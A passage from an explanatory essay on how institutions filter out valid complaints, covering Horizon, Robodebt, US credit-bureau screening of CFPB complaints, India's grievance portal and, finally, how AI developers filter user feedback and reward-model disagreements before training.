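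One of the bugs shows how separate corrections can hide a common cause. In October 2015, a branch in Dalmellington in Scotland received £8,000 in cash. The screen for accepting the delivery stayed open after the user had confirmed it, and each time the user pressed the key again, Horizon recorded the money again. It recorded the £8,000 four times in all, creating a shortfall of £24,000. When Fujitsu searched its records, it found 112 similar cases at 88 branches over the previous five years. The Post Office or the branches had corrected 108 of them at the time, but the bug had remained in the program throughout those five years.

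The judgment also describes sub-postmasters who reported in 2001 that sales they had not made were appearing on their screens. An engineer saw this happen at one branch, but Fujitsu closed the call as "no fault in product", on the grounds that nobody had ruled out user error. A sub-postmaster could hardly have ruled it out, since almost anything that appears on a till could in theory result from someone touching it.

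The helpline and the codes explain why many people at the Post Office did not see the pattern, but not what some of its managers did after learning of specific faults. In autumn 2010, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu met to discuss a bug that had hidden discrepancies at about 60 branches. According to the meeting notes, wide knowledge of the bug could damage branches' confidence in Horizon and affect legal cases in which sub-postmasters were challenging its data. That autumn the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, who had blamed Horizon for a shortfall. The jury convicted her without hearing about the bug, and she went to prison while pregnant.

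In August that year a senior manager, Rod Ismay, had written an internal report defending Horizon. Ismay told the inquiry that the managing director had asked only for reasons to be confident in the system. The report advised against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court, and any sign that the company doubted Horizon could halt its prosecutions. Auditing a sample of disputed shortfalls might have shown how often Horizon was at fault, but the risk to prosecutions gave the Post Office a reason not to find out.

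The first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, deals mainly with the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that some Post Office employees, senior and junior, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, yet the company "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The phrase "or should have known" covers managers who could have found a fault in their own call logs, as well as those who hid one.

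### Income averaging in Australia

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 until 2020, was a scheme for recovering benefit overpayments. Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office knew what employers had paid people over the year, but not in which fortnight. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the scheme divided the annual figure equally among the fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported.

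Suppose a student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then stops working and claims a benefit for the other 16, correctly reporting no earnings. The annual total is A$13,000, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. The scheme counts this average as undeclared earnings in each fortnight on benefits. If the first A$150 does not affect the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents, the supposed overpayment is A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,800 in total. The student, who owes nothing, is billed A$3,080, including the scheme's 10 percent recovery fee.

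Michigan averaged pay over a 13-week quarter, whereas Robodebt averaged it over a whole year, so even someone with steady work for six months could appear to have lied. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had used averages before, but mainly as a starting point. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that compliance officers used to select the cases with the largest discrepancies and often asked the person and the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the average. If they didn't respond, or their answer wasn't good enough, the department used the average to calculate the debt.

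According to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, staff ran the first version of Robodebt by hand from July 2015, and an online system started a year later. That system could handle most cases from letter to debt without an official looking at the file. After heavy criticism in early 2017, the department added a manual step before the system could use an average. This made little difference to accuracy because the official worked with the same average. In the three financial years from mid-2017, the department used averaging for between 52 and 66 percent of the debts it calculated.

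From the beginning, many people did not respond, including about 60 percent of the 2,600 people in a 2015 pilot. The department later reported that about 80 percent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20 percent an error rate, which the department denied. Neither figure measured the scheme's mistakes, because the 80 percent would include a student who ignored the letter and received a false debt of A$3,080.

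*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports a total of 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or cancel A$1.75 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 raised the cost to A$2.4 billion.

### The tribunal's 431 rulings

Valid complaints about Robodebt often succeeded on appeal, unlike many of those in Tennessee and Michigan. People could take a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed the evidence afresh. The tribunal's first tier heard these cases in private, without the department present, and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a second review, where the department had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decision.

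Shorten, then minister for government services, told parliament in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the tribunal had ruled against averaging 424 times, a figure he attributed to the Royal Commission. According to Kyrou, the Commission's final report puts the number slightly higher, at 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt because the department had used averaging. In about 114 others, the first tier accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. The department therefore lost about 79 percent of these cases, and it appealed none of its losses to the second tier.

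The 79 percent cannot be applied to everyone with a debt, because people who appeal are not typical. But some of the rulings did not depend on the person's circumstances. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, and so could not create a debt in law. If that was right, every debt based only on averages was invalid. Carney had ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and it left two of the questions unanswered in its written reply.

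The department's lawyers found no legal error in the ruling, so they saw no reason to challenge it. By the same logic, the department should have stopped averaging. It cancelled the debt in the case Carney decided but kept using the method for everyone else, since not every tribunal member rejected it. It also did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, although the government has a duty to act fairly when people challenge its decisions. Some of the 114 decisions in its favour might have gone the other way if the members had known about the ruling. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission noted that those decisions, unlike Carney's, had not considered the relevant law.

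Carney ruled the same way four more times that year. The government did not renew his appointment in September, though the Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer that it did so to avoid scrutiny.

### Thirteen thousand decisions a year

The Royal Commission found that neither the Department of Human Services nor the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes the commission's list of what was missing, which includes a way to follow the legal principles emerging from the decisions and a way to bring important cases to senior officials.

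The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at the Department of Human Services, defended this in evidence by saying that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Bundy had not read the 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable, or legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful. "I'd made the assumption these things had been resolved," Bundy said.

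Thirteen thousand decisions a year among 400 people is about 33 each, though the branch had other work. Nobody needed to read them all to find the pattern. The 545 decisions about averaging come to about 78 a year, or 0.6 percent of the total, so a random sample of 200 would have contained only about one and probably missed the pattern. But if the person who carried out each decision had recorded the tribunal's main reason, a count would have shown around 60 losses a year over one method of calculation. After a request in early 2023, Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, built a system that lets staff filter tribunal outcomes by keyword.

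### Ignorance and unwillingness

Robodebt hid its own errors from some of the people involved. People with false debts, welfare charities and journalists could not look up the tribunal rulings. According to Kyrou's account of the Royal Commission's findings, the secretary who had a legal duty to take account of those rulings did not receive them. Bundy's evidence suggests that even the manager of appeals knew little about them.

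In December 2014, before Robodebt began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that income averaging was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way of calculating overpayments would not change. Staff who used the method also raised concerns. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, took hers to supervisors and an internal help desk in early 2016, then wrote to the head of the Department of Human Services in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that the department did not engage with these concerns.

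The clearest sign of unwillingness is a recommendation from May 2018 not to challenge another adverse ruling. The official who wrote it warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The official therefore knew that the evidence was dangerous and wanted to keep it out of public view.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission then separately investigated the conduct of six people and reported in 2026 that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, while officials were preparing the proposal for cabinet, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either of them for prosecution, partly because their admissions to the investigation could not be used in a criminal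 trial. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the former minister who later became prime minister, about whom the Royal Commission had made damaging findings.

Wilson's conduct damaged a second feedback channel, the Ombudsman's investigation, which had begun in January 2017 and could have exposed the scheme's legal problem. Wilson's department eventually supplied the 2014 advice, but paired it with newer advice supporting averaging and gave a false explanation for the change in advice. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the department resumed it. Officials later told a new minister that the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's accuracy, which went beyond the report's findings.

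Later events make it doubtful that publishing the tribunal's rulings would have stopped Robodebt. In April 2018, Carney published an article arguing that the debts had no legal basis. The article worried some officials at the Department of Social Services, who obtained advice from an outside law firm that August. In its draft, the firm agreed with Carney. The department paid the bill, never asked for a final version, and let the scheme continue for more than a year.

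Two lawsuits finally forced the government to address whether averaging was lawful. Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court in February 2019, and within days the department recalculated her debt. Deanna Amato sued in June. The Royal Commission concluded that the government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging in both cases. Meanwhile, the head of the Department of Human Services persuaded the Ombudsman to drop a section on legality from a new report. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averages alone could not support a debt. The court made an order to that effect in Amato's case in November, with the government's consent.

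A few officials who did not want to change the scheme kept the tribunal rulings from people who might have insisted on changing it. A system for counting tribunal outcomes would have made that harder, because more people would have known about the rulings.

### Settled cases after Robodebt

Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended that the new body publish first-tier decisions with significant legal or policy conclusions, and that both departments bring important rulings to their senior officials. It also asked for better ways for frontline staff to report problems. The new law requires the new tribunal to publish such decisions, lets it compel an agency to attend a hearing, and creates a panel to rule on important questions. Most other members must consider the panel's rulings.

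Kyrou, who leads the new tribunal, believes that together these powers would have exposed Robodebt by March 2017. But he acknowledges that a department could still avoid a ruling by offering the person a favourable settlement. The tribunal's president could then only report the problem to ministers or to a review council. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government warned that the recommendations alone would not prevent another Robodebt. Carney argues that the reforms have restored ways to correct individual decisions but neglect harm to large groups.

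Settlements are also the main gap in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2024 study of four agencies. When people ask for a second review of a benefit decision, up to 81 percent of cases settle. Services Australia did not generally record why, and the Ombudsman could not establish the reason. Services Australia suggested that cases settle because its advocates explain the issues more fully at that stage and legal aid lawyers help people find better evidence. If so, the agency could put the same explanation in its first letter. But many of the original decisions might also have been wrong, and we can't tell from the number of settlements which explanation is right.

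The study recommends that agencies send their senior executives a quarterly report on trends in tribunal outcomes, including settlements, and use it to set measurable goals for better decisions. It also recommends training staff to use the new tribunal's powers to refer important cases upwards. The Ombudsman warns that staff may manipulate any measure that becomes a target. Case numbers can also be hard to interpret. Comcare, the workers' compensation agency, reduced its open tribunal cases from 805 at the end of 2019 to 397 in June 2023, partly by resolving disputes earlier. This shows that it closes cases faster, but whether it also makes fewer mistakes is unclear without an analysis of the settlements.

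Agencies told the Ombudsman that they rarely bring test cases, in which a court or tribunal settles a question that affects many people. They usually accept a decision they disagree with and treat it as confined to its facts, as the Department of Human Services did with Carney's. One recent dispute did reach the High Court of Australia. *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) concerned a young man whose weekly payslips did not line up with his benefit fortnights, so officials could not always tell in which fortnight he had earned the money. That uncertainty is much smaller than the one created by averaging a whole year's pay. The question was whether officials could count the money in the fortnight he received it, and the Federal Court of Australia had ruled for the department in 2025. The High Court's rulings bind every other Australian court and tribunal, so a case that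 reaches it can settle the point for everyone with a similar debt.

Few benefit claimants can afford to take a case that far. Since the mid-1990s, the Australian Taxation Office has addressed the same problem for taxpayers by paying their reasonable legal costs when a dispute could clarify the law for many others. It publishes a list of these cases, so people in the same position can see that they are not the only ones.

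## When complaints are doubted because of who sent them: credit reports and India's grievance portal

Post Office advisers missed the pattern in similar complaints because each saw only a few. America's three big credit bureaus noticed when complaints were alike, but treated the similarity as a reason to ignore them. They suspected that the complaints came from firms that charge people to clean up their credit records, and closed many without checking whether the records were wrong. The sender also matters on India's national grievance portal, which labels some people as habitual complainers.

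### How an American disputes a credit report

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion are private companies that hold files on more than 200 million American adults. Lenders, landlords and some employers consult these files, and nobody can opt out of having one. Most of the information comes from lenders and debt collectors.

Someone who finds an error in their credit report can dispute it with the bureau, the company that supplied the information, or both. The bureau must investigate unless it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous, in which case it must tell the person. Bureaus usually send the dispute to the supplier through a shared computer system called e-OSCAR, as a code with some text and any supporting documents. If the supplier checks only its own records, it may confirm a debt that it has put in the wrong person's name.

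People can also complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. The CFPB forwards each complaint to the company, which has up to 60 days to give a final answer. The company can report that it closed the complaint with an explanation or with relief, which usually means a change to the credit report. It can also send an "administrative response", which returns the complaint without addressing its substance. If the person says they have already disputed the error, the law requires the credit bureau to review the complaint and tell the CFPB what it did.

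Many of these complaints used to succeed. Between 2004 and 2007, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran an earlier version of the scheme, the bureaus reviewed complaints about more than 17,000 items and resolved 10,600 of them as the person had asked.

### Twenty similar letters in 45 days

In spring 2020 the bureaus changed how they handled these complaints without telling the CFPB. According to the CFPB (2022), by around April they were answering about half of the complaints they had to review with a statement that they suspected a third party was involved and would do nothing more. For another 30 percent, they said they would pass the complaint to their own dispute department, and the CFPB never learned the outcome. Experian relied on the first reply, Equifax initially relied on the second, and TransUnion used both.

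The filter was a set of rules. One standard reply told people that their complaint looked like the work of a credit repair company because it met at least one of several criteria, such as an email address used by several people or wording similar to that of more than 20 other complaints within 45 days. Certain requests to block information resulting from identity theft could also count against a complaint. The bureaus judged mailed disputes in much the same way. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) cites a congressional inquiry in which Experian said it considered the colour of the ink, while a TransUnion guide mentioned envelopes of the same size and colour.

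The bureaus had some grounds for suspicion. As many as 46,000 American businesses offer credit repair, and many charge illegal fees or mislead their customers. Some dispute accurate debts in the hope of getting a few removed. A study the bureaus commissioned found that nearly half of the complaints seemed to share language with others. The bureaus could also cite FTC guidance and some court rulings saying they need not investigate disputes that credit repair firms send them directly. The CFPB answered that this exception does not apply to the complaints it forwards, which a person's representative is allowed to submit.

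But shared wording is poor evidence of who wrote a complaint. The CFPB and the FTC publish sample letters for people to copy, and the CFPB found that the bureaus had rejected some complaints for using them. Some of the people the CFPB interviewed had followed free guides, self-help courses or advice on social media. Others had hired a firm, sometimes without knowing that it would complain to the CFPB. Even when the CFPB could tell that a complaint came from a unique source, only about a third of those complainants got a reply that dealt with their problem. When other companies suspect that someone has complained without the customer's permission, they typically contact the customer and ask.

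The bureaus had few people to ask such questions. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers to respond to disputes covering 38 million items, or about 900 items per worker each working day. Equifax cut its staff for disputes and complaints from 1,300 to 1,040 between 2019 and 2021, and attributed the cut to automation.

The CFPB announced in January 2022 that the bureaus had failed to review more than half of the complaints the law required them to review. The bureaus reported relief in fewer than 2 percent of complaints subject to this requirement in 2021, down from nearly 25 percent in 2019.

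The filter probably also created some of the repetition it was meant to detect. In 2019 about 35 percent of credit-reporting complaints came from people who had complained before, and by the third quarter of 2021 over half did. Some were presumably trying again because nobody had answered them, and anyone who pasted the same text added to the number of similar letters. Credit repair firms also had a new reason to hide their involvement.

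### When the bureaus relaxed the test

The bureaus cut back this screening between late December 2021 and April 2022. The CFPB inferred the dates from sudden rises in the number of individual replies, and used the change to test the bureaus' claim that the screened complaints were baseless. Among complaints that got an individual reply, the share with relief rose from 14 percent to more than 56 percent. If the bureaus' claim was right, letting more complaints through should have lowered that share. The CFPB compared only replies from staff who had worked in both periods, so the rise cannot be due to new employees.

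This is good evidence against the bureaus' claim, but the end of the screening can hardly explain the whole increase. Suppose a quarter of the later complaints would have passed the old test, and 14 percent of these still succeeded. The rest would need a 70 percent success rate to bring the average to 56 percent, which would mean the old test had been rejecting the best complaints. That is possible, because victims of identity theft often use standard legal phrases and attach good evidence. But the bureaus may also have become more generous to everyone after the CFPB publicly criticised them.

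A change in the mix of companies also exaggerates the jump. TransUnion, which had the highest rate of relief in the later period, sent only 8,800 of the earlier replies but 77,000 of the later ones. The rate still rose within each company, from 19 to almost 80 percent at TransUnion and by 22 percentage points at Experian.

People whose complaints the bureaus had screened out sent more than 230,000 further complaints, and nearly 24,000 of these people got relief after the rules changed. Some may have been complaining about a different error, so we cannot assume the bureaus had wrongly rejected all 24,000 people's earlier complaints. But the figure also leaves out everyone who gave up.

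The CFPB also looked at July 2022 complaints in which people had sent the same text and attachments to all three bureaus on the same day. Because Equifax seldom reported relief even when it had changed a credit report, the CFPB searched the replies for words such as "update" and "delete".

| Bureau | Complaints | Relief reported | Reply suggests a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 8,693 | 53 | 4,415 |
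| Experian | 8,454 | 2,441 | 2,327 |
| TransUnion | 8,685 | 3,876 | 3,614 |

Equifax's replies suggest a change in 51 percent of cases and Experian's in 28 percent. An error may appear in one bureau's file but not another's, which would explain part of the gap. None of it comes from differences between senders, because the same people wrote to all three bureaus.

### From 150,000 complaints to more than five million

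Credit bureaus and regulators do receive a very large number of complaints. The CFPB received more than 150,000 credit-reporting complaints in 2019. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at about 5.8 million, or 88 percent of all the complaints it received that year.

The CFPB names several overlapping causes. Credit repair firms use its portal as a business tool, and influencers on social media urge their followers to complain. New businesses promise to raise people's scores by disputing accurate information, and AI tools can now act on a person's behalf. The CFPB has not estimated how much each contributes, so nobody knows what share of the flood is due to AI. (Software developers have had a similar flood of AI-written bug reports.)

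AI makes a test for similar wording less reliable. In its 2023 report, the CFPB printed a letter that ChatGPT had written to correct a credit report, and warned that people who asked for such letters would get texts with many phrases in common. The test could therefore flag an honest person who used a chatbot once, and could miss a firm with a thousand customers that asked a chatbot to word every complaint differently.

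The number of complaints also overstates the number of people complaining. Anyone can name up to four companies in one session, and in 2020 people who complained about credit reporting sent an average of 3.4 complaints each.

The CFPB also filters complaints by sender. Between October 2021 and September 2022, it received nearly a million credit-reporting complaints and sent about 565,000 to companies. It attributes most of the difference to its efforts to stop third parties who hide their involvement. It writes to the people named in the complaints it stops to explain how to complain properly, but it does not estimate in its report how often its suspicions are wrong.

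### New hurdles in 2026

On 4 February 2026 the CFPB added three pages of notices that people must click through before they can complain. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026) quotes the first, which says in capital letters that people must dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the CFPB. The CFPB had received a letter from the bureaus' trade association a week before the change.

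A second set of changes followed on 24 June, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. People who create an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and the form tells third parties more clearly that they must identify themselves. The CFPB also plans to check postal addresses. It issued a new manual on how companies should classify their responses, and it is considering two more grounds for returning a complaint unanswered: the person has not first disputed the error with the credit bureau, or the user seems to be abusing the process.

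The CFPB argues that abuse of its complaint portal delays legitimate complaints, wastes companies' time and makes its data an unreliable guide to the market. It also says that some people use the portal to get around the dispute process Congress set up. Berry (2026), in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*, reports that the agency announced in August that it would stop publishing people's own accounts of their problems, calling them one-sided. These accounts had let people outside the agency look for patterns. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, notes that they had helped reveal problems with debt collectors, credit reports and payday loans.

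Consumer groups object to most of this. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* criticises the CFPB for not explaining how it will tell abuse from a legitimate grievance. It adds that the February notices appear even to people who want to complain about a mortgage. Chi Chi Wu of the centre argued in a statement from Americans for Financial Reform that the law creating the CFPB does not require anyone to contact a credit bureau first.

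One critic, Dean Kaplan, runs a debt-collection agency. He told National Mortgage News, in *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, that he expected further identity checks to deter honest people without stopping many frivolous complaints. The CFPB was also considering a limit on complaints from a single phone number or internet address, which Kaplan said would hurt families who share a phone and people who complain from a library or shelter. Joann Needleman, a financial regulation lawyer, defended the changes, saying that real disputes were getting lost among duplicates.

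A phone check at least uses evidence that the bureaus do not control. A rule that people must dispute with the bureau first is riskier if the bureau decides whether they have done so. About 90 percent of people who complain say they have already tried. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) finds that from 2024 to mid-2025 Equifax had a record of an earlier dispute in only about 37 percent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent, while Experian's figure was usually above 90 percent. Most people who complain do so about more than one bureau, so their behaviour probably doesn't differ that much between bureaus.

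A bureau that threw away someone's first dispute as suspicious might have no record of it. It could then return the person's CFPB complaint on the grounds that they had never disputed the error. TennCare's reasoning was similarly circular when it relied on its own records to decide whether a letter had reached someone. The CFPB tried a strict version of this rule in 2012, when it forwarded certain complaints only if people could give the tracking number of an earlier dispute. It dropped the requirement because some people no longer had the number and others had been unable to file a dispute at all.

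### Fewer corrections or more junk?

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, analysed the CFPB's data in early 2026 and found that two bureaus had become much less likely to resolve complaints in the person's favour. Experian did so for nearly 20 percent of complaints in 2024 and less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. ProPublica notes that the falls coincided with the Trump administration's cuts to the CFPB, which froze investigations and dropped enforcement cases. The bureaus replied that many complaints are illegitimate.

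Junk complaints can lower this rate on their own. If a bureau grants relief in 20 of 100 complaints, its rate is 20 percent. If it then receives another 100 junk complaints, it may still help the same 20 people, but its rate drops to 10 percent. The number of complaints upheld should stay the same unless examiners start detecting a different share of the valid ones, for instance because the junk takes up their time. To find out whether junk explains a falling rate, we need to compare the number of complaints upheld as well as the percentage.

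The fall in the relief rate between 2019 and 2021 fails this test. In 2019 the bureaus received about 90,000 complaints that they had to review, and nearly 25 percent, or about 22,000, led to relief. That is an average of 16,500 every nine months. In the first nine months of 2021 they received at most about 475,000 complaints, and 2 percent, or at most about 9,500, led to relief. The number of people helped fell by at least 40 percent while complaints multiplied. Part of the fall may be in reporting, because Equifax and TransUnion closed many complaints before they had finished investigating and may have corrected some reports later without the CFPB hearing about it.

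Growth in complaints falls even further short of explaining Experian's more recent drop in relief, from 20 percent of complaints to 1 percent. Experian would have needed 20 times as many complaints to help the same number of people, but total complaints to the CFPB only about doubled, from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. If complaints about Experian grew at the same pace, the number of people who got relief fell by about 90 percent. The CFPB confirms that the number fell and that Experian returned more complaints with administrative responses. Experian told ProPublica that it investigates all legitimate complaints, but did not answer specific questions about the decline.

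TransUnion is harder to judge, since its rate could halve if complaints doubled, even if it helped the same number of people. But it also told ProPublica that it now redirects some third-party complaints that lack enough documentation to an internal channel. The results of that channel are not public.

The three bureaus together closed 1.3 million complaints with relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. Since this is an increase of about 60 percent, the surge must have included many complaints that the bureaus themselves accepted. The total also hides the collapse in relief at Experian. Equifax faced much the same surge, but its relief mostly kept pace with its complaints. This may be because Equifax had settled a case with the CFPB just before the change of government and agreed to improve how it investigates disputes. Some of the difference may also come from labelling, because the CFPB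 has since learned that companies defined relief differently.

In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected the complainant of fraud. One credit bureau, which the CFPB does not name, returned more than 90 percent of them. The CFPB leaves these complaints out of its public database, so researchers who rely on that database cannot check whether the suspicions were right. They will also overestimate how often that bureau grants relief, because the total excludes the complaints the bureau refused to consider.

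### Habitual complainants in India

People in India can report problems with public services, such as an unpaid pension, through a national portal called the Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS). The portal sends each complaint to the ministry or state government responsible, where an official deals with it. AI software labels some complaints as spam, repetitive or habitual, and only authorised officials can see the labels. The portal also limits how many complaints one person can submit in a month.

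A busy official has good reason to want to know when one person has sent the same complaint 30 times, but someone whom the government harms repeatedly will also look like a habitual complainer. Suppose an error in a pensioner's record makes every monthly payment too small, and the pensioner complains each time. After a year there are 12 nearly identical complaints, all valid. If the official who closed the first one had corrected the record, the other 11 would not have been needed. Software that counts complaints cannot distinguish this pensioner from someone who complains for no reason unless it also uses data on whether anyone fixed the problem.

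People who file complaints for others face the same difficulty. A volunteer who does this for neighbours who cannot read would soon have a long record, and a monthly limit might force the volunteer to choose which neighbours to help.

Because the labels are hidden, a person cannot challenge one or even learn why officials seem to take less interest in their complaints. It is also unclear how much the labels influence officials, or whether an official may close a complaint because of its label alone. The government does not appear to have published an error rate for the labels, though it could estimate one by auditing a sample of complaints labelled habitual.

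The portal gained a chatbot in 2026. If it helps people write their complaints, it could be useful to those who struggle with official forms. But it might also give many complaints the same wording, as the sample letters did in the United States, and software that looks for repetition would have to allow for that.

CPGRAMS has one source of evidence that the credit bureaus' screening lacked. After officials close a complaint, a call centre asks the person who sent it how the case went, so the government does not rely only on the officials' account (a later section discusses these surveys). An unhappy answer does not prove that a complaint was valid, since people whose complaints officials rightly refused may be unhappy too. But the government could compare the answers of people with and without the habitual label. If both groups were equally likely to say that nobody had addressed their problem,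 the government would have reason to review how officials treat the label.

### What a sender's identity can show

Sometimes it matters who sent a complaint. A credit bureau needs to know that a request to change someone's file comes from that person or someone they have authorised, because otherwise an impostor could alter the file. Knowing the sender also helps an organisation group duplicates and notice when one firm is sending thousands of complaints.

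Who sent a complaint can also help predict whether it is valid. Suppose a bureau receives 1,000 complaints, 700 from credit repair firms and 300 from individuals. If 10 percent of the firms' complaints and half of the individuals' are valid, there are 220 valid complaints. If the bureau has time to review only 300, it makes sense to start with those from individuals. But if it permanently closes the other 700, it will reject 70 of the 220 valid complaints, almost a third.

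In practice the bureau has to guess who sent each complaint. If its test mistakes 100 of the individuals for firms, and half of their complaints are valid, the bureau will reject another 50 valid complaints. The detection rate will then be 100 out of 220, or 45 percent. The upheld rate is 50 percent with or without this mistake, so the bureau could not use it to detect the mistake.

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had a $240,000 student loan on her credit report that belonged to her former husband. She disputed it twice with the credit bureaus, then complained to the CFPB in June 2025. ProPublica reports that all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers, without addressing her evidence. In December she disputed the debt again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager that said she was not responsible for it. TransUnion replied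 by postcard that it did not believe the request had come from her. She sued all three bureaus the following month. TransUnion had good reason to confirm her identity before changing her file, but it could have checked the letter with the account manager regardless of who sent it.

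## Filters on the feedback used to train AI models

TransUnion sent Rebecca Sheppard a postcard saying why it had rejected her dispute, but people who mark a chatbot's answer as wrong generally never learn what happened to their rating. Developers use software to decide which feedback to trust before they train a model on it. Much of that software consists of other AI models, which may make the same mistakes as the model people are complaining about.

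### From a thumbs-down to a training example

Suppose a chatbot confidently gives a user the wrong due date for a tax return. The user clicks thumbs-down and writes that the date is wrong. This complaint must pass through several steps before it can change the model. Companies seldom describe these steps, but *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta improved the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions.

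Most users never rate an answer, so the largest loss of feedback happens before any filter runs. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on the heart emoji that users can add to replies from Meta's AI assistant. Only about 0.1 percent of replies got one. Other users complain in their next message, and a developer has to find those complaints in the logs. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations and labelled every user message that reacted to an answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model given the same task, found 36 percent of these messages. The researchers could calculate this rate only because they had read the conversations in full.

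Meta next removes conversations that fail its privacy and safety checks, then thins out near-duplicates. Software represents each user's prompt as a list of numbers, groups prompts whose numbers are close, and keeps only some from each group. This stops a few popular topics from dominating the training data. But if 5,000 people ask about the same tax deadline and object to the same wrong date, perhaps a handful of their conversations will remain. That count is the best evidence that the fault is common, and it is lost unless an engineer records each group's size before thinning. Meta adjusts the remaining sample to keep a suitable mix of languages, regions and purposes, but this does not restore how common each fault was relative to the others.

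Some feedback is sincere but useful only to the person who gave it. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found an error. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to decide whether each piece of feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model kept 47.9 percent of the feedback. A human reviewer then checked 165 of its decisions and found 86 percent correct and 7 percent incorrect, but lacked the knowledge to judge the rest. The 7 percent combines feedback that was wrongly rejected with feedback that was wrongly kept.

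Developers also pay people to choose the better of two answers, and they discard some of these comparisons too. In 2022, Anthropic left out comparisons in which the person expressed only the weakest available preference, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025).

The feedback that remains usually goes to an AI model for grading. This may be an LLM judge, a large language model that developers ask to grade answers or feedback, or a reward model, which is trained on past choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers use the reward model's scores to train another model. Meta relied mainly on the choices of trained annotators. It also built models to predict five user reactions, including a thumbs-down and written feedback, but used only the two that performed most consistently, which predicted a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation. This scoring therefore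 left out the most direct forms of complaint, although annotators could still mark bad answers.

Meta builds one of its training sets by generating several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. If no answer scores above a threshold, Meta drops the prompt. If the reward model gave low scores to correct answers about tax deadlines, the whole subject could disappear from this set, and only someone who examined the missing prompts would see why. Meta then selects the next round of data from conversations produced by the new model, so a fault can persist through the kind of retraining loop described earlier.

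Meta found at least one error shared by its chatbot and its reward model. The chatbot often answered Hindi speakers in English, and the reward model was biased towards English answers to Hindi prompts. The team collected failures from live conversations and asked people for extra comparisons to correct the reward model. On a set of difficult test cases, the failure rate fell from 75 to 1.5 percent.

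### How a reward model can discard its own corrections

A common way to clean human comparisons is to remove those that a reward model disagrees with. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examined public collections of comparisons and found such disagreements in most task categories. It recommends using a reward model's scores to filter out noisy examples. Many disagreements are probably mistakes by the human annotators. But if the reward model has a consistent fault, the filter will also remove the comparisons that could correct it.

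Suppose a reward model wrongly favours confident false answers. A developer has 1,000 human comparisons, of which 900 are correct and agree with the reward model, and 100 contradict it. In 60 of those 100, the person rightly chose a cautious, accurate answer over a confident false one. The other 40 are mistakes. The developer cannot tell the 60 from the 40, and could keep all 100, drop them or reverse their labels.

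| What the developer does with the 100 | Comparisons left | Correct labels | Accuracy | Corrections left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | 1,000 | 960 | 96% | 60 |
| Drops them | 900 | 900 | 100% | 0 |
| Reverses them | 1,000 | 940 | 94% | 0 |

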